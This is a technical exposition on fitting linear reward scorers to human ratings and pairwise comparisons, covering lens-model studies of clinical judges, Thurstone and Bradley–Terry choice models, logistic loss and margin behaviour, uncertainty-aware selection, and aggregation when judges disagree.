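The mean squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the spread of ratings around each item's average rating, which no choice of weights can change. The second is the mean squared difference between the scorer's output and that average rating. Minimising the total therefore minimises the second part, so the fitted scorer is the best linear approximation to the average rating. The mean is taken over the items in the sample, so common types of item count for more than rare ones.

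The best weights can therefore change with the mix of answers in the sample, even when the judge's ratings stay the same. If the sample contains ten answers that do both things, each rated 5, and one of each other type, the best weights change from (3.33, 1.33) to about (3.48, 1.48). If it contains no answers that do both, the best weights are (3, 1), and an answer that does both scores 4, although the judge would rate it 5. The weights depend on the mix because no linear scorer fits this judge exactly. If the judge had given answers that do both a 4, the weights would be (3, 1) for any mix that included at least two of the three types.

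Leaving out a feature also changes the remaining weights. Suppose the team never recorded whether an answer named a source. Only the two answers that address the question, rated 3 and 5, now affect the weight for doing so, and its best value rises from 3.33 to 4. That weight now includes part of the credit the judge gave for naming a source. The size of the increase depends on how often the two features occur together. With three answers that do both for every one that only addresses the question, the weight is 4.5.

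A fitted weight does not directly measure how much judges care about a feature. Chen and colleagues' weight of 5.56 rating points for length may partly reflect things that longer answers tended to contain and the other features did not capture. This does little harm when ranking similar answers, since length still predicts those things.

The results above describe the best weights for an unlimited supply of similar items, but a team has only a sample. Widrow and Hoff used 100 noisy letters on a 3 × 3 grid to test how much the sample matters. The best weights for all 100 letters misclassified 12 of them. In each of four trials, they then fitted the weights to ten letters chosen at random, and these weights misclassified 19 to 28 of the 100. On average, errors were about 92% above the minimum, close to the 100% that their theory predicted. They concluded that keeping the excess to about 20%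 requires roughly five times as many patterns as inputs.

Psychologists who fit linear formulas to human outcomes usually want more observations per feature. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), recommends 15 or 20. With fewer, giving every standardised feature an equal weight may predict new cases better than the fitted weights. Chen and colleagues had 29,347 answers for 12 features, far more than either rule requires.

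### Predicting better than the judge

A linear scorer fitted to one judge's ratings can predict the true answer better than the judge can. Long before people rated chatbots, psychologists established this in studies where the true answer later became known.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, with 11 scores per profile, and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic. Without using these diagnoses, Goldberg fitted a linear formula for each psychologist that predicted their ratings from the 11 scores.

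On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' predictions at 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. The gain mostly held on new cases. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the profiles and compared it with the psychologist on the rest, the formula did better 72% of the time.

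Goldberg attributes this to people's inconsistency. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. A fitted weight combines ratings from many profiles, so positive and negative errors largely cancel. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the fitted scores retain, on average, a share of the error variance equal to the number of weights divided by the number of items. In the worked example, with two weights and three items, two-thirds remains. With 861 profiles and 12 weights (one for each score and a constant), 1.4% remains, compared with 14% when the formula is fitted to 86 profiles.

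But a linear formula also discards any valid insight that is not linear, such as knowing that two scores mean something special in combination. Psychologists use the "lens model equation" to weigh this loss against the gain from consistency:

judge's accuracy = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula's accuracy = G Rₑ

Rₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and their best linear prediction, and Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the predictions of the linear formula fitted to them. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. C is the correlation between the two formulas' residuals, so it is positive if the judge has valid insight that a linear formula misses.

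For Goldberg's typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 gives 0.24 for the linear part of the psychologist's accuracy, and non-linear insight adds only about 0.05. The formula predicts better because the psychologist loses more accuracy through inconsistency than they gain through insight.

Averaging the judges' ratings had a similar effect, as expected. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula fitted to that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove, and it could not capture their non-linear insight. However, averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every new patient, whereas the formula needs no further ratings.

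The result holds on average across many other tasks. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected 78 papers covering 259 task settings (249 in the version published in 2008) and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and the accuracy of the linear formulas fitted to their judgements averaged 0.64. These are averages of study averages, so they don't show how often a judge does better than their own formula.

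Dawes doubted that the formulas' accuracy came from capturing the judges' expertise. He and a colleague compared them with formulas whose weights were random in size. They fixed only the sign of each weight in advance, based on whether a higher value of the feature should count for or against the outcome, and put all the features on the same scale. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

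| Task | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of artificial shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

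Random weights did about as well as the weights fitted to judges, and equal weights did better in all five tasks. This fits Goldberg's view that consistency helps, since a formula with random weights is perfectly consistent. But it also suggests that the sizes of the judges' weights contributed little compared with choosing relevant features and knowing their direction. If higher values of every feature predict a higher outcome and no two features correlate negatively, quite different positive weights give similar scores. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale.

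Rescaling the features can change whether a formula predicts better than the person whose judgements it was fitted to. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers predicted 44.4 firms correctly and their formulas 43.3, and 77% of the officers did better than their own formula. Several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and fitted the formulas again, 72% of the formulas did better than the officers. A linear scorer can only use a feature in the form it is given, which is one reason to use the logarithm of an answer's word count instead of the count.

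### Why shared bias survives

Averaging removes errors that vary from one rating to the next, but not errors that depend on the features. Suppose the judge in the worked example overrates every answer that addresses the question by one point, so the ratings become 4, 1 and 6. The best first weight rises by exactly one, from 3.33 to 4.33, and the second does not change. Collecting a thousand more ratings from this judge would make the estimate of the first weight more precise, but it would still be inflated.

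Adding judges helps if their biases differ, because one judge's liking for long answers can offset another's dislike of them. If they all overrate long answers, the pooled weight on length will still be too high. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a formula fitted to judges who share misconceptions will use the information just as badly as they do.

The clinical studies could measure such errors because they had diagnoses and grades to compare with. A team with only ratings can test whether a scorer predicts new ratings, but a scorer will do better on this test if it reproduces a bias that all the judges share. For example, if judges consistently give high ratings to confident mistakes, a scorer that also scores them highly will look more accurate on held-out ratings than one that gives them low scores. Finding the bias requires other evidence, such as checking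 the facts.

### Live feedback and TAMER

The studies so far used a fixed set of ratings. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) instead fitted a linear scorer while a person watched the system that was using it. In their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a trainer watches a program, for example one playing a game, and gives positive or negative feedback on what it does. The feedback is the rating, and the item rated is an action together with the situation in which the program took it.

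At each moment, the program computes features for every action it could take, predicts the feedback for each, and takes the action with the highest prediction. When feedback arrives, the program updates the weights using the error, which is the feedback minus the prediction. Knox and Stone used a linear scorer and gradient descent in their experiments, which makes this update the LMS rule applied to one rating at a time. If the trainer gives no feedback, the program makes no update, because the trainer may just have stopped paying attention.

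A small step size can leave the predicted feedback far from its true magnitude after a short session, but the program only needs to rank the actions correctly.

Most reinforcement learning programs try to maximise total long-run reward, so they must work out which earlier actions led to a later reward. TAMER maximises only the feedback expected for the next action. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because the trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before judging it. When a game moves too fast for people to respond to single actions, TAMER still has to spread each piece of feedback over several recent actions.

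In *TAMER* (2008), the same two researchers tested the method on Tetris, where the program cleared an average of more than 50 lines per game by its third game. They describe this as an order of magnitude faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. In the later experiments, trainers were told to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training.

Knox and Stone suspected, without testing it, that trainers become stricter as the program improves, so that the same move earns less praise later. There would then be no single best set of weights. A constant step size prevents the LMS rule from settling when the ratings are fixed, but it is useful here because it lets the weights keep adjusting as the trainer's standards change.

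TAMER also lets the trainer correct the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer rates a bad action too highly, the program takes that action, the trainer marks it down, and the predicted feedback for that action falls until another action has a higher prediction. This works only while the trainer keeps watching and recognises bad actions. With a fixed set of ratings, no one corrects the scorer when a program starts choosing items that no judge has seen. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to deep networks, for tasks whose situations take far more numbers to describe.

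## Fitting comparisons with a linear scorer

Squared error requires a target number for each item, which a comparison doesn't provide. A judge who picks answer A over answer B shows only that A seemed better at the time. Fitting scores to such choices requires a model of how scores lead to choices. Psychologists had such a model long before anyone trained a reward model.

### Scores plus noise

Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that people contradict themselves. A person who compares the same two specimens on different days may prefer a different one each time, so the quality they feel in a specimen can't be a fixed number. In his model, felt quality is the item's score plus random noise, and the judge picks whichever item feels better on that occasion.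 A beats B when

s_A + noise_A > s_B + noise_B

How often this happens depends on the score gap, s_A − s_B, and on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone used normal (bell-shaped) noise. If the noise on each item is independent and has standard deviation σ, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 appears because both items contribute noise. Thurstone used the formula backwards, to get from choices to scores. If A wins 70% of the time, a table of the normal distribution gives z = 0.524, so the gap is 0.524 × 1.414 = 0.74 in units of σ.

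Equal and independent noise was the simplest of Thurstone's five cases. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, and the shared part of the noise then cancels. If a fine specimen instead makes its neighbour look worse by contrast, the noise in the difference grows, and the same share of wins implies a larger gap than it would under independent noise. Thurstone also applied the model to groups of judges, provided that the group is not "split in some curious way" by its prejudices.

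Assuming equal noise can distort the scores. A companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, whose noise levels are 2, 3 and 4.5. The score gap is 2 between A and B and 3 between B and C, yet judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. A model with equal noise would make the two gaps the same size, although the second is 50% larger.

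### From normal noise to Bradley–Terry

The model that most reward-model developers use dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

It follows from Thurstone's account if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes this connection, and the proof takes only a few lines. Gumbel noise falls below any value z with probability exp(−exp(−z)). Let u = exp(−noise). Then u exceeds any positive number x with probability exp(−x), so it behaves like the waiting time for a random event that happens once per minute on average. The condition for A to win becomes

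u_A / e^(s_A) < u_B / e^(s_B)

Dividing the waiting time by e^(s_A) gives the waiting time for an event that happens e^(s_A) times per minute. A wins if its event happens first, and the chance of this is A's share of the combined rate, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

With suitably matched units, normal and Gumbel noise give win probabilities that never differ by more than about one percentage point. The relative difference is largest when one item is far better than the other. Where normal noise predicts one upset in 1,000 comparisons, Gumbel noise (the Bradley–Terry model) predicts about five.

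In both models, score gaps add up, so if A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, A should beat C 88% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 89% under normal noise. A team can check whether A wins about that often, though telling 88% from 89% would take thousands of comparisons. Thurstone later stressed in *The Measurement of Value* that his method allowed such checks of internal consistency, even though its unit was "frankly subjective".

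### The logistic loss

Thurstone converted each pair's share of wins into a gap, so he needed many comparisons of the same pair. Reward-model data rarely contain the same pair twice. Developers therefore fit single comparisons directly, by looking for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most probable. Taking the negative logarithm of each probability turns this into a loss to minimise. If g is the winner's score minus the loser's, the logistic loss on one comparison is

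loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−g))) = ln(1 + e^(−g))

The slope of the loss with respect to g, the winner's score minus the loser's, is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the scorer gave to the actual winner. Gradient descent therefore increases g, with a step proportional to 1 − p.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Probability given to the winner | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 |
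| −1 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.047 |

A pair pushes hard when the scorer ranks it wrongly and hardly at all when the scorer ranks it correctly by a wide gap. The push never changes sign, so it never lowers a winner's score for being too far ahead, as the LMS rule can. It also never exceeds 1, however wrong the scorer is. A judge's mistake can still matter a good deal, because when the scorer puts one item 3 points ahead of another, a single judgement against that item pushes as hard as 20 judgements for it.

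### Feature differences

A linear scorer's gap depends only on how the two items' features differ:

g = w·x_winner − w·x_loser = w·d, where d = x_winner − x_loser

The gradient step on one comparison is

w ← w + η(1 − p)d

This is the Widrow–Hoff rule with 1 − p as the error and feature differences in place of features. As Liu and colleagues point out, this procedure is logistic regression on feature differences. Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, so a team can use existing software.

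The two features from the earlier example record whether an answer addresses the question and whether it names a source. A judge prefers an answer that does both to one that only addresses the question, so d = (0, 1). Starting from zero weights with a step size of 1, the scorer gives the winner a probability of 0.5, and the weights become (0, 0.5). A second comparison with the same d takes them to (0, 0.88). The judge then prefers an answer that only addresses the question to one that only names a source, so d = (1, −1). The scorer had given this outcome a probability of 0.29, so the push is 0.71 and the weights move to (0.71, 0.17), a bigger change than either of the first two comparisons caused.

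The logistic loss is convex in the weights, like the squared error. Its curvature is p(1 − p) times that of half the squared error on the same feature differences. Since p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, gradient descent can safely use step sizes up to four times as large.

### What comparisons leave open

Any feature that is the same for both items, such as the length of the prompt, has a difference of zero, so its weight never moves from its starting value. A constant added to every score for one prompt also cancels when the scores are subtracted. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fix the constant by requiring the weights to add up to zero. When every item has its own weight, this picks one of the many solutions that give the same predictions.

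If the team records which answer appeared on the left and predicts whether that answer won, a constant term measures the judges' preference for the left-hand position and keeps that preference from distorting the other weights.

The assumed noise sets the unit of the score. Doubling the noise has the same effect on the judges' choices as halving every score. If two groups value the same things but one is twice as noisy, the weights fitted to the noisier group will be half as large. A gap of 1 therefore represents a 73% win rate among the judges in the data, not a fixed amount of quality. Some practitioners divide every score by a "temperature", which changes the unit explicitly. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 1.

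### Ten comparisons of one pair

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons. The average loss is

0.7 ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^(g))

where g is now A's score minus B's. Its slope is p − 0.7, where p is the forecast chance that A wins. The slope is zero when the forecast matches the observed share, so the best gap is ln(7/3) = 0.85. With a step size of 1, gradient descent takes g from 0 to 0.20, 0.35 and 0.46, and near the end each step removes about a fifth of the remaining distance. Ten comparisons don't measure the gap well. Its standard error is about 0.69, so a rough 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 2.2.

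If A wins all ten, the average loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which keeps falling as g grows and has no minimum. Each step of size 1 adds 1/(1 + e^g) to the gap, so the gap keeps growing by smaller and smaller amounts, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

| Steps | Gap | Forecast chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% |

The forecast depends on when the team stops training. Ten straight wins are weak evidence that A has a 99.9% chance of winning, since they would happen about 6% of the time even if A's true chance were 75%.

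A common remedy is to add a penalty on large weights to the average loss. In this example the penalty is (λ/2)g², which makes the best gap finite for any record of comparisons.

| Record | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wins of 10 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 10 wins of 10 | no finite best gap | 3.36 | 1.63 |

The penalty shrinks every gap, including those well determined by the data. Its strength should also depend on the amount of data. A hundred wins out of a hundred give the same average loss as ten out of ten, so a fixed λ gives both the same fitted gap, despite the extra evidence. Dividing λ by ten when there are ten times as many comparisons corrects this. If λ = 0.1 suits ten wins, then λ = 0.01 suits a hundred, and the fitted gap rises from 1.63 to 3.36.

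### When a finite best fit exists

In 1957, Lester Ford gave the exact condition for a finite best fit to exist when each item has its own free score. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. The best fit is then unique apart from the shared constant.

A score can diverge even when the comparisons link all the items. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other, and both have won every comparison with C. C's score then falls without limit, though a single win for C would stop it. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A meets Ford's condition. Its best fit gives all three items the same score, and so a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

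A linear scorer uses the same weights for every item, so the condition concerns the differences between the compared items' features. Finite best weights exist unless some change in the weights would increase at least one winner's lead without reducing any other. If some set of weights predicts every comparison correctly, the data are separable and no finite best weights exist, because doubling those weights doubles every lead. When finite best weights exist, they are unique if the feature differences vary in every direction, which is the condition from the squared-error case applied to differences.

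Because items share weights, an item that has won every comparison can still get a finite score if judges ruled the other way on pairs with similar feature differences. Separable data are very unlikely with twelve features and thousands of comparisons from inconsistent judges, but they are common when the features come from a language model. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 numbers per answer for LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023. If a team has 3,000 comparisons and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, some set of weights reproduces all 3,000 verdicts, even if the judges chose at random.

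### Which direction the weights take

On separable data the weights grow forever, but ranking two items requires only their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction settles down. After t steps of gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest set of weights that gives every winner a lead of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t, so ŵ eventually determines the direction. This is the maximum-margin direction. For weights of a given length, it makes the narrowest lead in the training data as wide as possible.

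This happens because the push, 1 − p, is close to e^(−g) when the lead g is large. A pair with a lead of 10 pushes about 150 times as hard as a pair with a lead of 15. In the long run, only the pairs with the narrowest leads still move the weights, and their feature differences determine the final direction.

Suppose answers have two features, the number of good points and the number of sources, and we have two comparisons. In one, the winner makes one more good point, so d = (1, 0). In the other, it cites two more sources, so d = (0, 2). The shortest weight vector that gives both winners a lead of 1 is (1, 0.5), so a good point gets twice the weight of a source. The table shows gradient descent on the summed loss, starting from zero with a step size of 1.

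| Steps | Weight per good point | Weight per source | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7.6 | 1.8 |

The scorers in all four rows rank both training pairs correctly, but they rank some new pairs differently. After one step, the scorer gives more credit for an extra source than for an extra good point, and after ten steps it gives more for the good point. The judge never expressed a view on this trade-off, so the ranking depends only on the algorithm and the stopping time. After a million steps the ratio is still some way from its limit of 2. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the error in the direction typically falls only in proportion to 1/ln t.

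Like the squared-error fit, this one goes to a particular solution among many that match the data, but here the limit doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also notes. The limit does depend on the method. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, can converge to a different direction.

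There is some reason to want a wide margin, since standard theorems guarantee better accuracy on new data for predictors with larger margins (*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, 2022). Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why it can help to keep training after the scorer gets every training pair right, even while the loss on held-out data rises. The loss can rise while the number of held-out mistakes falls, because each remaining mistake adds more to the loss as the weights grow. The predicted probabilities also move towards 0 or 1, so a team that needs well-calibrated probabilities should stop early or use a penalty. Shrinking the penalty towards zero leads to the same maximum-margin direction as training without one.

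### How far off the fitted weights can be

Zhu and colleagues derived an error bound for linear scorers under strong assumptions. The true score must be linear in known features, judges must choose exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, and the team must cap the length of the weights at some value B, which also keeps the fit finite on separable data. With n comparisons and k features, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

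‖ŵ − w*‖_(Σ + λI) ≤ C √((k + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

ŵ is now the fitted weights, w* the true ones, and C a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The matrix Σ is the average of ddᵀ over the comparisons, so it summarizes the feature differences the judges saw. When λ is zero, the left side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted score gaps over the pairs that judges compared. A small positive λ handles directions in which the compared items never differ.

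Ignoring λ, the bound scales with √(k/n) when k is large. Using four times as many comparisons halves the bound, while doubling the number of features means about twice as many comparisons are needed to keep it the same.

The factor γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest score gap that the limits on weights and features allow. The printed lemma uses half that gap, but the proof requires all of it. If the largest gap is 3, γ is 0.045. If it is 6, γ is 0.0025 and the main term of the bound is 18 times as large. The bound covers the worst case, in which every pair has this largest gap.

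### When the top-scored item is a poor choice

The bound limits the average error over the pairs that judges compared. A team that picks the item with the highest score needs a stronger guarantee, because one badly overrated item can lead it to pick the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-item example. The version below omits a feature that is zero for all four items. The true weights are −1 and 0.1.

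| Item | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Suppose judges compare A with B 999 times and B with C once. C is better than B, but B wins that one comparison with probability 0.27. No other comparison involves the first weight, so if B wins, fitting raises that weight as far as the cap allows, to about 1.36. A and B then outscore D, and the team picks an item at least one point worse than the best one. The root-mean-square error over the 1,000 compared pairs is only about 0.1, because the error in the first weight affects just one of them.

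Comparing A with B another million times would not reduce the 27% risk, which comes from the single comparison of B with C. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in this example stays above 0.1 for any number of comparisons.

Their remedy is to choose by a pessimistic score, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

pessimistic score = ŵ·(x − v) − f √((x − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − v))

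The vector v holds the features of a reference item, and f is the right side of the error bound. The result is the item's smallest lead over the reference across all plausible weights. The table uses C as the reference, with λ = 0 and an illustrative f = 0.095.

| Item | Fitted score | Allowance | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| B | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
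| D | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

D now ranks first, although no judge compared it with anything. It differs from C only in the second feature, and the 999 comparisons of A with B give a good estimate of that feature's weight. With other samples C may narrowly beat D, but the shortfall is then only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall of the pessimistic choice in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

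How well the repair works depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest the feature vector that appears most often in the data, which here would be B's, since B is in every comparison. But relative to B, C and D are the uncertain items. With the same f, the pessimistic score then picks A or B whichever way the single comparison goes, which is worse than ignoring uncertainty. The guarantee is useful only if the data cover the difference between the best item and the reference, and a team can't check this without knowing the best item. The team can rely only on the weaker guarantee that the chosen item will be nearly as good as any item whose difference from the reference the data cover well.

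Another solution is to collect the missing comparisons. The same square root, applied to the difference between two items, measures how uncertain the gap between their scores is. In the example, this uncertainty is more than 30 times as large for B and C as for A and B, so the next labels should compare B with C.

### Rankings, ties and degrees of preference

The model for rankings, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

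P(A, then B, then C) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

With scores of 1, 0 and −1 this gives 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49. Gumbel noise leads to this formula too, because the waiting-time argument works for any number of items. If the judge names only the best item, the probability is just the first fraction.

A team can fit the full formula or split each ranking into pairs and use the Bradley–Terry loss, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu and colleagues show that both methods approach the true weights if judges follow the model, and that the full formula is more precise in large samples. The model predicts choices poorly when some options are near-copies. If A and B are equally good, it predicts that each wins half the time. Adding a second copy of B cuts A's predicted share to a third, although a judge who slightly prefers A would still pick it over both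 copies.

Thurstone allowed no verdict of "equal". Rao and Kupper's model adds a threshold τ ≥ 0, and the judge calls a tie when neither item feels better by more than τ. Writing σ(z) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and g for s_A − s_B,

P(A wins) = σ(g − τ), P(B wins) = σ(−g − τ), P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Davidson's model instead adds a term for ties to the Bradley–Terry fraction. With ν ≥ 0 controlling how common ties are,

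P(A wins) = e^(s_A) / T, P(tie) = ν e^((s_A + s_B)/2) / T, where T = e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + ν e^((s_A + s_B)/2)

Whether a team can safely discard ties depends on the model. Under Davidson's model, the remaining comparisons still follow Bradley–Terry with the same gap, but under Rao and Kupper's, discarding ties exaggerates the gap. For example, with a true gap of 1 and τ = 0.5, A wins 62% of the time and B 18%, so the fitted gap is ln(0.62/0.18), or about 1.23.

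More thresholds can represent degrees of preference. For "slightly better", "better" and "much better" with no ties, and thresholds 0 < τ₁ < τ₂,

P(A much better) = σ(g − τ₂)

P(A better) = σ(g − τ₁) − σ(g − τ₂)

P(A slightly better) = σ(g) − σ(g − τ₁)

and the same formulas with −g describe B. With g = 1, τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 2, these probabilities are 27%, 23% and 23%, and the remaining 27% goes to B. Fitting estimates the thresholds along with the weights. A simpler option is to multiply the logistic loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, which treats one verdict of "much better" as three separate wins. Nothing in the judges' answers supports that exchange rate, whereas the thresholds come from the data. But judges use these words differently, so a single set of thresholds won't suit all of them.

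## When judges disagree and one score must serve all

The Bradley–Terry model treats every disagreement between judges as noise around each item's one true score. If judges want different things, fitting the model still gives each item a single score, and the loss function determines whose preferences that score reflects.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Suppose 60% of judges rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. No judge contradicts themselves. A team compares every pair equally often and pools the results, so A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The table fixes C's score at zero.

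| Item | Wins against the other two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0 |

B gets the top score, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. The fit predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, but B wins only 40%. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because these percentages are already exact.

The slope of the loss with respect to an item's score is the item's forecast wins minus its actual wins, so the two are equal for every item when the loss is lowest. If each item also gets half a win against itself, forecast wins are the same increasing function of score for every item, so an item with more actual wins has a higher score. Voting theorists call this number of wins the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooling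 comparisons from judges with different preferences ranks items by Borda count.

The result depends on which comparisons the team makes. Without C, A would score higher than B. With C included, A gets the highest score only if the team compares A with B more than twice as often as it compares each of the other pairs. Each extra paraphrase of C also helps B, giving it another full win while A gets only 0.6. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone must then decide when two answers count as close.

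Many developers replace the individual verdicts on each pair with the majority's before fitting. The fit then ranks items by how many of these majority votes they win, which puts A first. Both rankings are defensible. The Borda count favours widely acceptable items such as B, which no judge ranks last, whereas 40% rank A last. Its critics say it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

### Hidden context

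Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's verdict but isn't an input to the scorer. Examples include the judge's identity and the instructions the judge followed. Anthropic's public preference data, for instance, combine comparisons in which judges looked for helpful answers with others in which they looked for harmless ones.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total, and that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point less useful to each of them and 10 points more useful to each of the others. Mentioning it then raises average usefulness by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the answer that does so loses 80% of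 its comparisons with one that doesn't, and so gets the lower score.

Minimising squared error on ratings would recover the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. The average would favour the answer about the grant if a point meant the same to every judge, but often it doesn't.

Judges can also gain by lying. In the example with A, B and C, the majority group can give its favourite, A, the top score by claiming to prefer C to B. B then wins fewer comparisons, and A leads once slightly more than a third of the group lies this way.

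### Cycles

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each item wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, so all three get the same score, as they would if judges could not tell them apart. The team can distinguish the two cases only by going back to the comparisons, where the scores predict 50% for every pair and are 20 points off the actual rate of 70%.

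Judges who are each consistent can still produce a cycle as a group. If a third of them rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. Consistent judges can't bring all three figures to 70%, because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences. If all three do reach 70%, at least a tenth of the judges must have cyclic preferences themselves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons.

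### How a linear scorer can overrule everyone

If every judge prefers X to Y, a Bradley–Terry fit with a free score for each item still scores X higher than Y, provided that the judges are consistent and the team compares all pairs equally often. Any judge who prefers Y to a third item also prefers X to that item, so X wins at least as often as Y against every other item. X also beats Y, so it has more wins overall and gets a higher score.

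The best-fitting linear scorer can rank an item below one that every judge likes less. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen with any of a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, even if each judge's own preferences are linear in the same features.

Suppose answers have two features, the number of sources and the number of caveats. Sixty percent of judges like both but value one source as much as three caveats. The other 40% want short answers and dislike both features equally. In nearly all the pairs, the answers differ by one source or one caveat. Either way, 60% of judges choose the answer with more of that feature, so the best weight for each feature is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

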